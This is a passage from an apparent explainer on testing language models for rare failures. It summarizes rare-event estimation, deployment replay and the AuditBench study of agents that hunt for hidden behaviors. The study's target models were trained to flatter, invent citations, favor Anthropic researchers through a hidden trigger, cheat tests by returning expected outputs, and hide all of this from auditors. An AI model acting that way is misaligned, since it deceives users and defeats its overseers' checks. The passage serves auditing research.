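*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also specifies the distribution its prompts come from, and varies it across experiments. It estimates the probability of a rare behavior, such as endless repetition, under a given distribution. To do this, it uses successive conditioning, which replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones. If each of three steps has a probability of 1 in 100, given the step before, the final event has a probability of 1 in a million, but a tester can estimate each step's probability from a moderate number of samples.

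A company with real user traffic can use it instead of modeling users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations users had with an earlier OpenAI model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, this method correctly predicted whether error rates would rise or fall 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

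Replaying conversations measures common failures well but can miss very rare ones. If a sample of 100,000 conversations contains no failures, the true rate could still be about 3 in 100,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 30,000 failures in a billion conversations. Input search is most useful for failures this rare, because it can find candidates that sampling would miss. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, so they have to rely more on search and public data.

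### Which tools help an auditor

An auditor usually doesn't know what behavior to look for, so a search has no obvious target. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent finds hidden behaviors with different tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents that described the behavior, then trained all of them not to confess, using one of two methods.

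The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it named ten possible behaviors, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Each configuration had 16 runs per model, or 896 in all.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
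| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

*Prefilling* means choosing the first words of the model's reply. The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Unlike the other tools, they had another language model write a varied set of prompts, run them all, and return the results to the agent.

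The tool most relevant to realism has the target model write the user's messages. One hidden behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When the target model wrote the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. This gave the agent a plausible trigger without any optimization. The agent followed up and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

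This advantage may depend on how the model learned the behavior. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Behaviors that emerge during normal training might be even harder to find, since fine-tuning on a single behavior tends to leave clear traces.

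None of AuditBench's configurations used GCG, EPO or a similar search, so its results don't show how optimized inputs would compare. White-box tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

Good evidence also didn't always lead the agent to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. SAE latents pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often underused their tools, never calling plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Optimized prompts would probably present the same difficulty, because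 someone still has to work out which part of the prompt matters and what else would have the same effect.
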